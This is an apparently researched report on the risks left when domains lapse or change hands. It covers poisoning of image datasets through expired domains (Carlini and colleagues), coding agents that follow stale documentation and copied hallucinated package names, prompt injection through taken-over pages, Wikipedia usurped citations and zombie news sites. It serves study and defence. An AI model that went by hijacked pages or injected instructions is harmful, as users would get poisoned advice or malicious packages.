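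Other unclaimed names in the scan had been claimed before, and some of these were expired domains. If the domain was in proper use when the vendor wrote the file, an agent that follows the file today shows residual trust just as the health app does. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, stressed this sort of case in an interview. A harmless instruction from a real company can become dangerous when somebody abandons the name and somebody else claims it. Tom's Hardware doesn't report how many of the references were of this kind.

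The scan also found abandoned subdomains on hosting services, where a customer's site has an address under the host's own domain. A stranger can claim the customer's old address, but a registration lookup shows no change because the host has held the main domain throughout. The idea of an ownership epoch still works if it refers to control of the subdomain, but it needs a different check, because only the customer or the host can confirm that the customer still has the account.

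An invented name can also end up in documentation. Aikido's *agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands* traces a package name that a model made up and that spread to 237 code repositories through "skills", files of instructions for agents. A researcher at Aikido, a security company, claimed the name before any attacker did and saw real attempts to download the package. An agent that reads one of those repositories copies the name rather than inventing it, so testing how often the agent invents names would miss the problem.

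Most llms.txt files are probably never read. Common Crawl cites a study by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, which found that 28% of 137,210 domains published the file and that 97% of those files received no requests. Pandex's experiment suggests that the files agents do read can still cause serious trouble.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* recommends that companies clean up their documentation, since agents are unlikely to stop acting on it soon. A single clean-up would remove the names that nobody holds today, but like other one-time checks, it would miss names that lapse later.

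## Split-view poisoning of web-scale datasets

Some of the largest datasets for training AI models also depend on a one-time check. They are lists of web addresses, and the files stay on other people's websites.

An image dataset of this kind consists of pairs (url_i, c_i), where url_i is the address of an image and c_i is its caption or label. The organisation that compiles the list collects each pair at a time t_i and publishes the pairs without the images, either because the images take up too much space or because of copyright or privacy concerns. LAION-5B, a list from the nonprofit LAION, has 5.86 billion pairs, and its images would fill several hundred terabytes. Each user therefore downloads the images from the original sites at a later time t_i′, and whoever holds a domain at t_i′ decides what the user gets from it.

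Suppose that in 2021 such a list included a photograph from Larkmoor's site with the caption "child using an inhaler with a spacer". A research group that downloads the dataset in June 2026 requests the photograph from the same address and receives whatever the remedy company has put there, still paired with the charity's caption. This is a split view, in which the content somebody vetted at an address differs from the content a later visitor receives.

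Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, gave the name "split-view poisoning" to deliberate use of this gap. To poison a dataset is to plant examples in it that make a model trained on it misbehave. Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker could plant such examples and had studied what would follow. Carlini and colleagues asked whether a stranger with little money or skill could get them into a large dataset at all. (Their paper also covers malicious edits to Wikipedia, timed to land just before a snapshot.)

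### How much of each dataset was for sale

The researchers studied ten image lists published between 2010 and 2022. They looked up every domain on each list from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and classed a domain as expired only if all four lookups returned the error for a name that does not exist. A name in its redemption period gives the same error, but nobody else can register it yet, so they called an expired domain "buyable" only if at least one registrar was offering it in August 2022. They left out names that speculators already held.

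They then sorted the buyable domains by images per dollar and added up what a fixed budget would buy. The purchase and download figures in this table are lower bounds.

| Dataset | Year | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 | Added after the study |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 | Added after the study |
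| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 | Added after the study |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 | Perceptual only |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 | Added after the study |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 | Added after the study |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 | Added after the study |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 | None |
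| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 | Already present |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 | Already present |

The paper's text states that an attacker with $1,000 could control 0.02% to 0.79% of each dataset, but its table supports only 0.01% to 0.61%. An earlier version gave the higher range for a budget of $10,000, so the researchers probably changed the budget without updating the range. Even the lower range starts at 0.01%, the share that earlier poisoning attacks often needed.

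The best-known result is that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images at about 0.15 cents each. The price per image rises as the cheapest domains are used up, so $1,000 buys control of only 0.05% of the same dataset, about 200,000 images at an average of half a cent. The fees are yearly, and the attack reaches only people who download the images while the attacker holds the domains, so the attacker has to keep paying.

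Older lists have more expired domains, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, while the researchers were writing the paper, and they tested it the same day. That day, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that someone could buy for a total of $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the list, and some of the earliest domains had expired by the time they published it.

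The count excludes domains that new owners had re-registered before May 2022, because the lookup returned a result for them. It measures what a new attacker could have bought, not the share of images whose domains had already changed owners.

### How often people still downloaded the lists

Buying the domains would achieve little if nobody were still downloading the images. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset (the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random) and logged every request from August 2022. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers.

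The researchers counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their six domains, including at least one from each, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset. For CC3M, this cut the count from 51,000 image requests a month to 28,000. The true download counts are probably higher, because the test excludes companies that spread a download over many machines and anyone downloading a subset of a larger dataset, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which is drawn from LAION-2B-en.

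Even so, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. The evidence that these were real downloads is strong. Many IP addresses requested the images in the order of the published list, which is random, so an ordinary crawler would have had no reason to follow it. The traffic also matched img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading such lists, with 77% of it carrying a browser signature built into that tool.

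The researchers' server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received a poisoned image. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner. Nobody had accepted the offer when the researchers wrote the paper.

### The search for earlier attacks

Anyone could have done this for years, so the researchers also looked for signs that someone had. They searched for domains whose images and ownership had both changed since the dataset's release.

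For CC3M, the researchers could compare downloads with the original images. Among domains hosting more than ten images, they found one candidate for poisoning. It belonged to a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. He was not attacking the dataset, but anyone who downloaded CC3M at that time got his advertisement with the old captions attached. An exact comparison turned up two more candidates, but both were domains that had lapsed and gone back to the same owners, with the images saved in a different format.

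The search of LAION-400M was much weaker because the researchers no longer had the original files, only CLIP embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a picture shows. Judging by these embeddings, about 183 million images on 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had changed between November 2021 and August 2022. The researchers inspected a random sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found none that looked malicious. A search like this would detect a large, crude attack but could easily miss a thousand well-chosen images.

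### What a thousand images can do

A buyer of expired domains controls only the images, because the captions stay in the published list. Earlier attacks on this type of model had let the attacker choose both, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether controlling the images alone was enough.

Their target was a CLIP model, which learns from pairs of images and captions to place matching ones close together. It can then classify a new picture by finding the nearest label. The researchers found 1,000 images on buyable domains whose captions included the word "apple" and replaced each with the one picture they wanted the model to classify as an apple. According to an explanation quoted in IEEE Spectrum, so few images suffice because nothing else in the dataset teaches the same association.

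The researchers repeated this for ten labels, keeping the total price of the domains under $1,000. In a second test, they used captions that LAION had marked as unsafe to try to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion reject ten harmless pictures. They made the replacements in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained one model on it. The first attack worked for six of the ten pictures and the second for nine.

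The 1,000 images for each target picture make up 0.00025% of the dataset. But to save money, the researchers combined all twenty attacks in one training run, so up to 20,000 images, or about 0.005%, were poisoned. The paper does not report how well each attack would have worked alone.

Each attack in these tests changes only how the model treats one chosen picture. The attacker also needs captions that mention the right thing, so 40,000 images at the lowest price may be less useful than 1,000 more expensive ones. Nobody poisoned a model that people were using. The experiment shows that an outsider could get images into the training data, and that images of this kind can mislead a research model. The study did not test whether they would have the same effect on a commercial model, which depends on how its developer filters the data.

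### Hashes and what they cost

In principle, the defence is simply to check each downloaded image against a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that comes out different if the file is changed at all. The maintainer publishes h_i = H(x_i) beside the address and caption, where H is the hash function and x_i is the image the maintainer saw at t_i. The user downloads x_i′ and discards it unless H(x_i′) = h_i. An attacker who holds the domain can still delete the image, but any replacement will fail this check.

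In the earlier comparison with certificates and wallets, a plain list of addresses is a check-once system. Adding hashes introduces a check at every download, but of the file, not of who holds the domain. If the remedy company kept serving Larkmoor's photograph, the photograph would pass the check, as it should.

Most mismatches are harmless, however. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that images on the web often change for reasons such as a site redesign. The researchers compared a 2018 copy of CC3M with one from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Strict checking would discard the other 1.8 million, more than half of the original dataset, although the researchers had looked for attackers and found none.

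COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, which change little when an image is only resized or saved in another format. But they give little protection against an attacker, who can adjust a false image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added cryptographic hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset. Two of the other four datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had hashes, but users mostly ignored them. Neither has an official download tool, and among the six most popular unofficial tools for each, only one checked the hashes.

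The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference in 2024 objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no flaw in the checks themselves. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks, as did three more released since the first version of their paper. To explain why, they said that LAION had made the hashes for LAION-400M optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

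The reviewers are right that the remedy was well known, but many users will decline it because it discards two thirds of the data.

### The datasets since 2024

LAION has since used the hashes to find and remove links to suspected child sexual abuse images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained such links, and LAION withdrew the dataset. LAION (2024) describes the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which has 5.5 billion pairs. Child-protection organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes of known illegal images and links. LAION compared these, and further hashes from the Stanford researcher, with the ones it had computed in early 2023 because of the Carlini study. It removed 2,236 links without opening any of them.

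LAION adds that the hashes keep unknown images out of new copies of the dataset, since only files that match a checked image can enter. This holds only for users who compare the hashes, and it depends on when LAION computed them. LAION assembled LAION-5B in 2022 and computed the hashes some months later, so each hash records what was at the address in early 2023. If a domain changed hands in between, the hash matches the new holder's image. The defence that Carlini and colleagues described assumes that the maintainer computes the hash before any attack, ideally at t_i. The result for COYO-700M suggests that even the day of publication can be too late for a few images.

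People still use the old lists. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) searched LAION-400M for personal details in pregnancy ultrasound pictures because the dataset was publicly available and many developers had trained models on it. It is harder to tell how much current commercial image generators depend on such lists. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION-Aesthetics, but that developers have since become cautious about disclosing their data.

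Researchers who download from these lists don't always check that they are getting the original image. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) drew 10,000 pairs from the safer edition of Re-LAION-5B. It kept a link if the link was properly formed and the server answered a HEAD request, which asks about a file without fetching it. A dead domain fails this test, but one that a stranger has re-registered and put back online can pass. The consequences were probably small here because the pairs were used for comparison, not to train a generator.

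*Theia* (2026) describes a more elaborate download of Incidents1M, a list of labelled pictures of accidents and disasters that also comes without the images. The software checks that each file is complete, which keeps out partial downloads and error pages saved as pictures. When a link is dead, it takes another from the 1.7 million remaining. These are sensible measures against link rot, the gradual disappearance of pages from the web. But the check would still accept a well-formed image from a domain's new holder, even if it were the wrong picture.

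Other projects include checksums. *CHICO* (2026), a dataset of museum and archive records from the European online collection Europeana, lists an address and a checksum for each image so that users can verify what they retrieve. These three research projects don't establish how common either practice is.

Dataset makers can avoid the problem by distributing the images themselves. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that LAION's lists expose users to dead links and poisoning, and offers a dataset of openly licensed images. Because these licences let others store and share the images, the dataset's maker can give every user the same files. However, most pictures on the web have no such licence.

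LAION still publishes lists of addresses. According to LAION's *Open by default*, its video dataset LAION-BVD contains 1.3 billion addresses, all of them "platform-specific". If that means large video platforms, expired domains are a smaller risk than for images scattered over millions of small sites, because a large platform is unlikely to let its domain expire.

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with partners in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, warns organisations not to assume that web-scale datasets are clean. It recommends that they use hashes to detect tampering and digitally sign each dataset when they ingest it. The signature protects the data only from then on, so an organisation could sign a dataset containing images that were poisoned before the download. Detecting those changes requires a hash from the party that originally vetted the images.

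### The same gap in live search

Carlini and colleagues studied datasets, so applying their idea to answer engines is an inference, though a fairly direct one. A search engine's index corresponds to the published list. The crawler visits the page at t_i, and the answer engine later loads it live, which corresponds to the download at t_i′.

| | Image dataset | Answer engine |
|---|---|---|
| Record from t_i | Address and caption | Address, stored text and ranking |
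| What the new holder controls | The image | The whole live page |
| What he can't rewrite | The caption | Other sites' links, and the stored text until the next crawl |
| What happens at t_i′ | A user downloads the list | The engine fetches the page |
| Updates to the record | Rare | At each new crawl |

Someone who takes over a web page has more freedom than someone who takes over a domain that hosts images, because they write the text the model reads. They can make a false claim or add a prompt injection without working through somebody else's captions. They also need far less material, since poisoning the CLIP model took 1,000 images for each target, while one page may be enough to change an answer if the engine relies on it. But a bad page affects only the answers that draw on it, whereas a poisoned model carries its error wherever people use it.

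The cost estimate also doesn't apply to retrieval. The price of $60 for 40,000 images depends on a public list that anyone can sort by cost. Search engines don't publish their rankings in bulk, so someone who wants to influence answers about inhalers has to find a lapsed domain that ranks for those questions.

The biggest difference is that search engines keep crawling. A dataset list can stay the same for years, but a search engine revisits Larkmoor's address and replaces its copy, which may correct its view of the page. If the remedy company has put up a page about herbal tea, the new copy no longer matches a question about cleaning a spacer, and the page should drop out of those results.

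If the company has written its own page on cleaning a spacer and included its products in the advice, the new copy still matches. The crawl then adds the company's text to the index, and the clinics' old links may still raise its ranking.

A crawl of this kind also removes evidence. In late May, comparing the live page with the stored one would have shown a difference. After a crawl in June the two match, and the only remaining difference is between the company's page and the one the clinics read when they made their links. Finding it requires a copy from before 15 May. Carlini and colleagues describe the same difficulty with Common Crawl, whose operators repeatedly collect pages from across the web. They have no trusted original to compare a page with, and a legitimate page may change by any amount between two visits.

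This is also why a fixed hash can't protect most web pages. A charity will update its advice, correct a phone number and add the date of its next meeting, and each edit changes the hash just as a takeover would. Even though people rarely revise photographs, more than half of the surviving CC3M images failed the hash check after five years. An engine that required a match for pages of medical advice would reject the sites whose owners maintain them and keep those that nobody has touched.

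Checking a page for similarity rather than an exact match has the same weakness as a perceptual hash. The company could copy the charity's article from an archive and change only the recommended cleaning product, which is the part that matters to the parent. The page would still be almost identical to the old one.

Hashes remain useful for content that should not change, such as a published study in PDF form or an archived copy of a page. For ordinary pages, the test the researchers used to look for past attacks is a better model. It required both the content and the domain's ownership to have changed, since either change alone usually has an innocent explanation. The test is less reliable at detecting changes of ownership, because the registration records it used may not show a sale at an expiry auction.

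## Encyclopedia references and old news sites that changed hands

Wikipedia's editors also need a copy of the earlier page when a source they have cited changes hands. A Wikipedia reference usually gives a page's address and title, and sometimes the date an editor read it, but not its text. The editor vouches for the page she read, but readers who follow the address may find a different one after the site changes owner, so a split view can arise here too.

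Suppose that in 2019 an editor of an article on inhalers wrote that parents should let a spacer dry in the air, and cited Larkmoor's page. On 15 May 2026 the footnote starts leading to the remedy company's site, without anyone editing the article. A reader who finds a page about herbal tea there can see that it doesn't support the sentence, but a lightly altered copy of the charity's own article would make the footnote look sound. A conscientious editor who rechecks the source in August may then change the article to match the copy, which would put the company's advice in the encyclopedia without the company ever editing it.

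### How many references have stopped working

The best-known figures on link rot come from the Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, Pew tried to load just under a million pages that Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2023. A quarter of them no longer worked, including 38% of those from 2013. For 16% of the sample, only the page was gone, and for the other 9%, the whole domain had stopped working.

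That 9% includes lapsed domains that nobody has re-registered and domains whose holders have only switched off the server. When a domain has been re-registered, an old page on it falls into the 16% if the new holder's site returns an error for that page, and counts as working if the site returns anything else.

The researchers also followed just over a million reference links from 50,000 random English Wikipedia articles. They found that 11% were dead, compared with 5% of links on news pages and 6% on government pages. They report that 54% of Wikipedia articles have at least one dead reference. That seems to be a share of the 82% of sampled articles that have reference links, so the share of all articles is probably nearer 45%. They don't say how many of the dead references were on dead domains. If the proportion is the same as in the general sample, about 4% of all reference links point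 to a domain that has stopped working, but this is a guess.

For a newer count, the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) compared Pew's 5.4 million addresses with the Wayback Machine, its store of old web pages. About 26% were dead, and the archive had copies of 16%, so roughly 10% had vanished from both. Another 18% still worked but had no copy in the archive. If a cited page in that 18% changes hands, there may be no earlier text to compare with the new one. (Smaller archives could hold some of these pages.)

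The Internet Archive also sampled 88,000 outgoing links from *New York Times* pages published in 2013. It found that 40% were dead and that it had copies of 96% of the dead ones. The 96% is probably too high, because the sample came from newspaper pages that were already in the archive. Old Dominion University researchers studied 27.3 million web addresses archived between 1996 and 2021. About 65% were dead in 2023, and many of the domains no longer appeared to be registered.

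None of these figures measures how many references lead to somebody else's content. Chapekis and colleagues left out pages whose content had changed, and the Internet Archive relied on server status codes and did not read the pages. Larkmoor's page would have counted as dead in late April and as working in June.

There is little evidence on how many cited domains are open to registration. A blog post, *Expired domains in the most popular Wikipedia articles* (2021), lists about 4,100 unregistered domains that the most-read English articles cited at the time. One of those articles had more than 28,000 visits on 1 September 2021. The post doesn't explain how its author compiled the list or how many articles the search covered, so we can't calculate a rate from it. No peer-reviewed study seems to have repeated the count. The post recommends the list to search marketers as well as Wikipedia administrators,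 so people have probably registered some of the domains since.

Search marketers look for expired domains among dead Wikipedia references. In *The Link Lazarus Method*, Yesilyurt (2025) writes that he checked such references over several years and found numerous expired domains with links from authoritative sites. He claims to have saved $300,000 on link building. He is reporting his own success, but his account shows that dead references have a commercial use.

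### The "usurped" status

Wikipedia's citation templates, the forms editors fill in to create a reference, have a field for the state of the link. The field takes effect only if the editor has also supplied the address of an archived copy, according to the documentation reproduced on the wiki of the organisation Climate Change AI.

| Status | Where the reference's title leads | Original address |
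|---|---|---|
| Live | The original page | Linked from the title |
| Dead (the default) | The archived copy | Still linked |
| Usurped or unfit | The archived copy | Hidden from readers |

Wikipedia's *Link rot/Usurpations* describes usurped domains as typically legitimate ones that expired and that somebody then took over for spam, phishing or other fraud. A citation template can leave a dead link in view because it does no harm, but a usurped link might send the reader to malware or a casino. Under the page's guidance, editors look for an archived copy for each citation and, if there is one, link to it and set the status to "usurped".

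If there is no copy but the source also exists off the web, as a newspaper article or journal paper does, the editor removes the address and keeps the citation. If the source existed only on the web, the editor removes the whole citation because nobody can verify it any more. In Larkmoor's case, a copy from February would let the editor keep the footnote. Without one, the sentence about drying a spacer would lose its source, even if the advice was good.

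When a reference is a plain link with no template, editors wrap the archived address in a separate "usurped" marker. The marker also stops automated tools from converting the reference to another format and accidentally restoring the original link. About 8,200 pages now contain it. That count excludes references that use the status field, so the total number of pages with usurped sources is higher.

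When an address is hidden, readers of the article don't see the link, but the template still requires the original address, which stays in the source text. A program that reads the source text can still pick it up.

### What the bots catch and what they miss

InternetArchiveBot does most of the routine repair of broken links on Wikipedia. *Characterizing "Permanently Dead" Links on Wikipedia* (Nyayachavadi, Zhu and Madhyastha, 2022) reports that the bot requests every outgoing link in an article and treats a link as broken if the final status code is not 200 ("OK"). The bot then adds the archived copy made closest to the date an editor added the link. That copy is the most likely to match what the editor read and to come from the same ownership epoch.

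The bot's test for broken links is less reliable after a domain changes hands, because the new holder's page normally returns 200 and the bot leaves the link in place. If the bot had visited the inhaler article in late April, while Larkmoor's address was returning errors, it would have added a copy of the charity's page. From 15 May it would have found a working link. The bot is even less likely to detect the change when a domain is sold at an expiry auction.

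Nyayachavadi and colleagues examined 10,000 links that the bot had labelled "permanently dead" because it found no usable archived copy. When they requested the links again in March 2022, 1,650 returned HTTP status 200. One led to a parked domain, and another, which had given basketball results from a 2017 sports event, now redirected to an unrelated football page.

To check which links really worked, the researchers replaced the last part of each address with 25 random characters, creating an address where no genuine page should exist. If the original and altered addresses redirected to the same place, or returned text that was more than 99% similar, they counted the original link as broken. They made an exception for login pages. Only 305 of the 1,650 links passed. Most of the other 1,345 may well be on sites that still belong to their old owners, because many sites send requests for missing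 pages to the home page instead of returning an error. The study doesn't separate these from domains that had changed hands.

This test would catch a gambling operator that sends every visitor to the same casino, but not the remedy company. The company rebuilt one page at the charity's exact address, so a random address on the same site would return something different.

For nearly half of the permanently dead links, the Internet Archive first tried to copy the page only months or years after an editor had cited it, and by then the page was gone. The researchers recommend checking and archiving each source soon after somebody adds it. This would also help with usurped domains, because editors can't restore the original text if nobody saved it.

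People find many of the takeovers that bots miss. Editors can report dead or moved domains on Wikipedia's URL change requests page, and bot operators then change the links across many articles. Operators from other language editions can follow the same page. By November 2024, one operator was on the nineteenth numbered batch of gambling takeovers, labelled "JUDI", the Indonesian word for gambling. One site in that batch had hosted photographs of European fish, and about 18 articles cited it when it began redirecting to online slot machines.

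A second site in the batch had been a source for 655 pages before a gambling business bought it. The editor who reported it added that Citation bot, a tool that tidies references, had changed the titles of these links, presumably after reading the new titles from the live pages. If so, a maintenance tool put the buyer's wording into the encyclopedia, much as a conscientious editor might add the remedy company's advice.

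Automatic repair also makes the opposite mistake of treating working links as dead. According to another request, InternetArchiveBot kept adding archived copies for working pages of Finlex, Finland's legal database. A stricter test for takeovers would probably cause more of these errors, which volunteers would have to undo.

The problem is worse for scholarly indexes, because they can add new material from an address as well as link to it. Retraction Watch's *Three journals' web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions* (2023) describes a journal that stopped publishing in 2021. The Web of Science, a large index of research papers, still contained 59 papers under the journal's name for 2022 and 2023, all of which may have come from the hijackers. The domain of another journal, the *Journal of Academic Leadership*, was for sale for $3,000 in December 2021 and had been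 sold by March 2022. A fake journal now uses it. Scopus, another index, listed the compromised link and later removed it.

### Newspapers and blogs revived by strangers

A news site that reappears under its old name and covers its old subjects is harder to recognize as a takeover than a casino on a fish site. The *Daily Tidings* of Ashland, Oregon, was founded in 1876. Haas (2024), in *AI slop is already invading Oregon's local journalism*, says the paper closed in 2023. Ashland.news corrected this in its reprint of the article, saying that the paper stopped in 2021 and its parent company, Rosebud Media, survived until 2023. The paper's domain became inactive when Rosebud closed, and a new *Daily Tidings* soon appeared with eight listed contributors.

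None of the eight was reporting from southern Oregon. Two were correspondents for the London-based *Daily Mail*, and two others had once worked as journalists in the area. The byline that appeared most often may have been that of Joe Minihane, a British author. It ran on ten stories in his first month, from places that would take more than 1,200 miles of travel to visit. Minihane had been to Oregon once, on holiday in Portland. He and two other journalists told Haas that they hadn't known the site was using their names or pictures. After Haas began contacting the supposed staff, more than half of them disappeared from the site, and other names replaced theirs on existing stories.

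The stories were often about real events. Bert Etling, a former editor of the *Tidings* who now runs Ashland.news, found his reporters' work on the *Tidings* site with new headlines and altered wording but nearly the same quotations. Oregon Public Broadcasting, where Haas works, found its stories there too. Checking a copied story against other outlets would therefore tend to confirm it. A person or an AI system that counted agreeing sources would find two, although only one newsroom had done any reporting.

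The motive seems to have been advertising revenue. The site carried banners and videos from Google and other advertising companies, which can earn a few dollars for every thousand appearances. Google removed its adverts from some pages after Haas contacted the company, but the main page still had them on 2 December 2024. According to the site, a Texas company called Difference Media had bought the paper in 2021, but an official there told Haas that the company owned no newspapers. Rosebud's owner, Steve Saslow, asked lawyers to pursue the operators. They told him that the operators were outside the United States, probably in China, and he decided that the search wasn't worth the cost. In January 2025, *The case of the zombie newspaper in Southern Oregon* (Chávez and Haas, 2025) still described the site as taken over by AI-generated content.

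Haas doesn't establish exactly how the operators got the domain. An inactive domain may have lapsed, or its holder may have sold it. Minihane's own website is a clearer case. He didn't pay to renew the domain, and in March 2024 somebody took it and filled the site with praise of his journalism. Links in the text offered to sell essays to school students.

Press reports in 2024 described two better-known revivals. The Hairpin, a women's website that closed in 2018, lost its domain, and a Serbian entrepreneur filled the site with AI-generated articles. The Unofficial Apple Weblog, which AOL closed in 2015, came back with machine-written articles under the names of former staff. After one former staff member, Christina Warren, objected publicly, the site replaced the names. The new owner said it had bought this domain from Yahoo, which held it after AOL. If so, a search for lapsed domains would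 have missed the sale.

### Three routes into an AI answer

An old reference or a familiar name could affect an AI answer in several ways. The system might open the cited page, it might find the page because old links raised its ranking, or the model might recognise the outlet's name from training and treat the outlet as reliable. The link-rot studies and Haas's reporting didn't examine AI systems, so they tested none of these possibilities.

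With a cited page, an engine answering the parent's question would read the Wikipedia article on inhalers, open the Larkmoor footnote to check the advice and find the company's page. The nearest test is the Pandex experiment, which didn't include encyclopedia references. Its coding agents installed packages that a vendor's documentation named, but they needed the packages to finish their task, whereas an engine can answer a question from Wikipedia's text without opening a footnote. If an editor has marked the citation as usurped, an engine that reads the displayed article will find only the archived copy, so Wikipedia's practice should protect well against this route once somebody notices the takeover.

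A search engine doesn't need to read the encyclopedia to rank a site. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) describes how spammers exploit old links to an expired domain, but neither it nor Yesilyurt's account tests this on AI answers. Wikipedia's links are a weaker example than the clinics' links to Larkmoor, because Wikipedia tags them "nofollow" to ask search engines not to count them. A cited site may still gain from links on other websites that found it through Wikipedia. Google's rules on buying lapsed names to exploit old links also affect how well this route works.

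The outlet's name could matter even if no old link survived. A model whose training data includes decades of references to the *Daily Tidings*, but perhaps not its closure, may treat it as a local newspaper when the name turns up in search results. Netcraft's 2025 test of login addresses didn't measure whether models treat familiar names as more reliable than unfamiliar ones. The effect could also fade or reverse, because models trained after December 2024 may have coverage of the takeover in their training data.

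To test this, researchers could give a model the same article twice, once under the *Tidings* name and once under an invented one, and compare how often it relies on each. They would have to supply the pages directly, because in a live search the ranking would also affect how often the model relies on each version.

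## How search engines treat repurposed domains

A repurposed domain is a re-registered domain whose new content has little to do with the old site, such as a school's former address that now hosts a casino site. If a search engine still counts the old links to the school, the casino may outrank sites that earned their own links. An answer engine that picks its sources from those results may then retrieve the casino's page.

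### How a new holder inherits a ranking

PageRank, the formula that Google's founders published in 1998, scores a page by the pages that link to it. In its simple form, the score of a page A is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

where T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is a damping factor, usually 0.85. Each linking page splits its score equally among the pages it links to, and the damping factor reduces what they receive.

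Suppose ten clinic pages link to Larkmoor's page on cleaning a spacer. Each has a score of 1, which is about average in this version of the formula, and each contains five links. Each clinic page passes on 1/5 = 0.2, so the ten together pass on 2, and Larkmoor's page scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 2 = 1.85. A new page with no links to it scores 0.15. When the remedy company puts its own page at the same address on 15 May, that page also scores 1.85, because the formula doesn't depend on who holds the domain or what the page contains.

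The company can also pass the score on. If its page links only to its online shop, the shop scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 1.85, or about 1.72, even though no clinic has linked to the shop. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, describes search marketers who buy an expired domain and redirect the entire domain to another site for much the same reason.

Google's rankings now use far more than links, so 1.85 doesn't predict where the remedy company's page would appear today. Google explains in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) that its main ranking systems judge individual pages by many signals and also consider some signals about the whole site. According to its spam policies, Google generally presumes that a page, even a new one, matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. This could help the remedy company while the charity's pages remain in the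 index.

Search marketers often judge an expired domain by an "authority" score from a commercial service. Google warns that these scores don't correspond to any of its own signals, so a high score isn't evidence that Google still counts the domain's old links.

### Resetting a domain's history

Google's *Information retrieval based on historical data* (2005), which it filed as a patent application in 2003, describes a way to deal with inherited links. A search engine compares a page's text with its anchor text, the words that other sites use when they link to it. If the two no longer match, the domain may have changed completely, so the engine estimates when the change happened and ignores or discounts links from before that date. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Updated Google Patent Hints At Linkage Penalties and Site Expiry* (2008), a later version of the text mentions a different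 party buying an expired domain.

If Google ignored all ten clinic links, the remedy company's page would score 0.15, like any new page. If it halved their weight, the page would score 1. But the method would probably miss the company, because the text of the clinics' links is something like "how to clean a spacer" and the company's page is still about cleaning a spacer.

The patent also suggests that a link may deserve more weight if somebody has recently updated the page containing it, on the theory that they would have removed a bad link. This could make matters worse, because a clinic that corrects its opening hours could add weight to its link to Larkmoor's address without anyone having opened the link.

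The patent also suggests watching a domain's registration for frequent changes of contact details, nameservers or hosting company. It treats domains paid for several years ahead as more likely to be legitimate, which would favour a spammer who pays for five years over a small charity that renews annually.

A patent doesn't show that Google used the idea, but documentation for one of its programming interfaces suggests that the company at least records the relevant dates. The documentation lists fields for the day a domain was last created and the day it last expired, both counted from 1 January 1995, and Google counts the dates of links in the same way. Larkmoor's new creation date would be day 11,457, and a link that a clinic made on 1 June 2014 would be day 7,091. Software could compare these numbers to tell that the link belonged to an earlier registration. The documentation doesn't show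 whether rankings use these fields, and the comparison would miss a name sold at an expiry auction.

Google has said publicly that there is no benefit in buying a domain only for its search traffic. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Know When Domain Names Change Ownership* (2019) reports that a member of Google's webmaster team wrote this on a help forum in January 2019. He also wrote that Google understands when domains change ownership and that a name "won't necessarily" rank for its old queries. A domain buyer replied in Strategic Revenue's *Google Say's Don't Buy Domains for Past Rankings* that removing a site's rankings just because its owner had changed would be absurd. The buyer has an interest in the matter, but he also admitted that redirecting a name with many links had become much less rewarding.

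Bill Slawski, who studied search patents, gave a better argument for the same view. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Changing Domain Name Ownership Whois Information & Google Search Ranking Impact*, he doubted that Google would lower a site's value just because its owner changed, since companies merge and sell each other websites. He thought Google might reset a domain if its content and links also changed drastically. Carlini and colleagues used a similar two-part test when they looked for past attacks on image datasets.

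Google made a rule against this practice in 2024 because it had become more popular, which is hard to reconcile with the company's 2019 statement. If lapsed names had brought no benefit, fewer people would presumably have bought them.

### What the policy forbids

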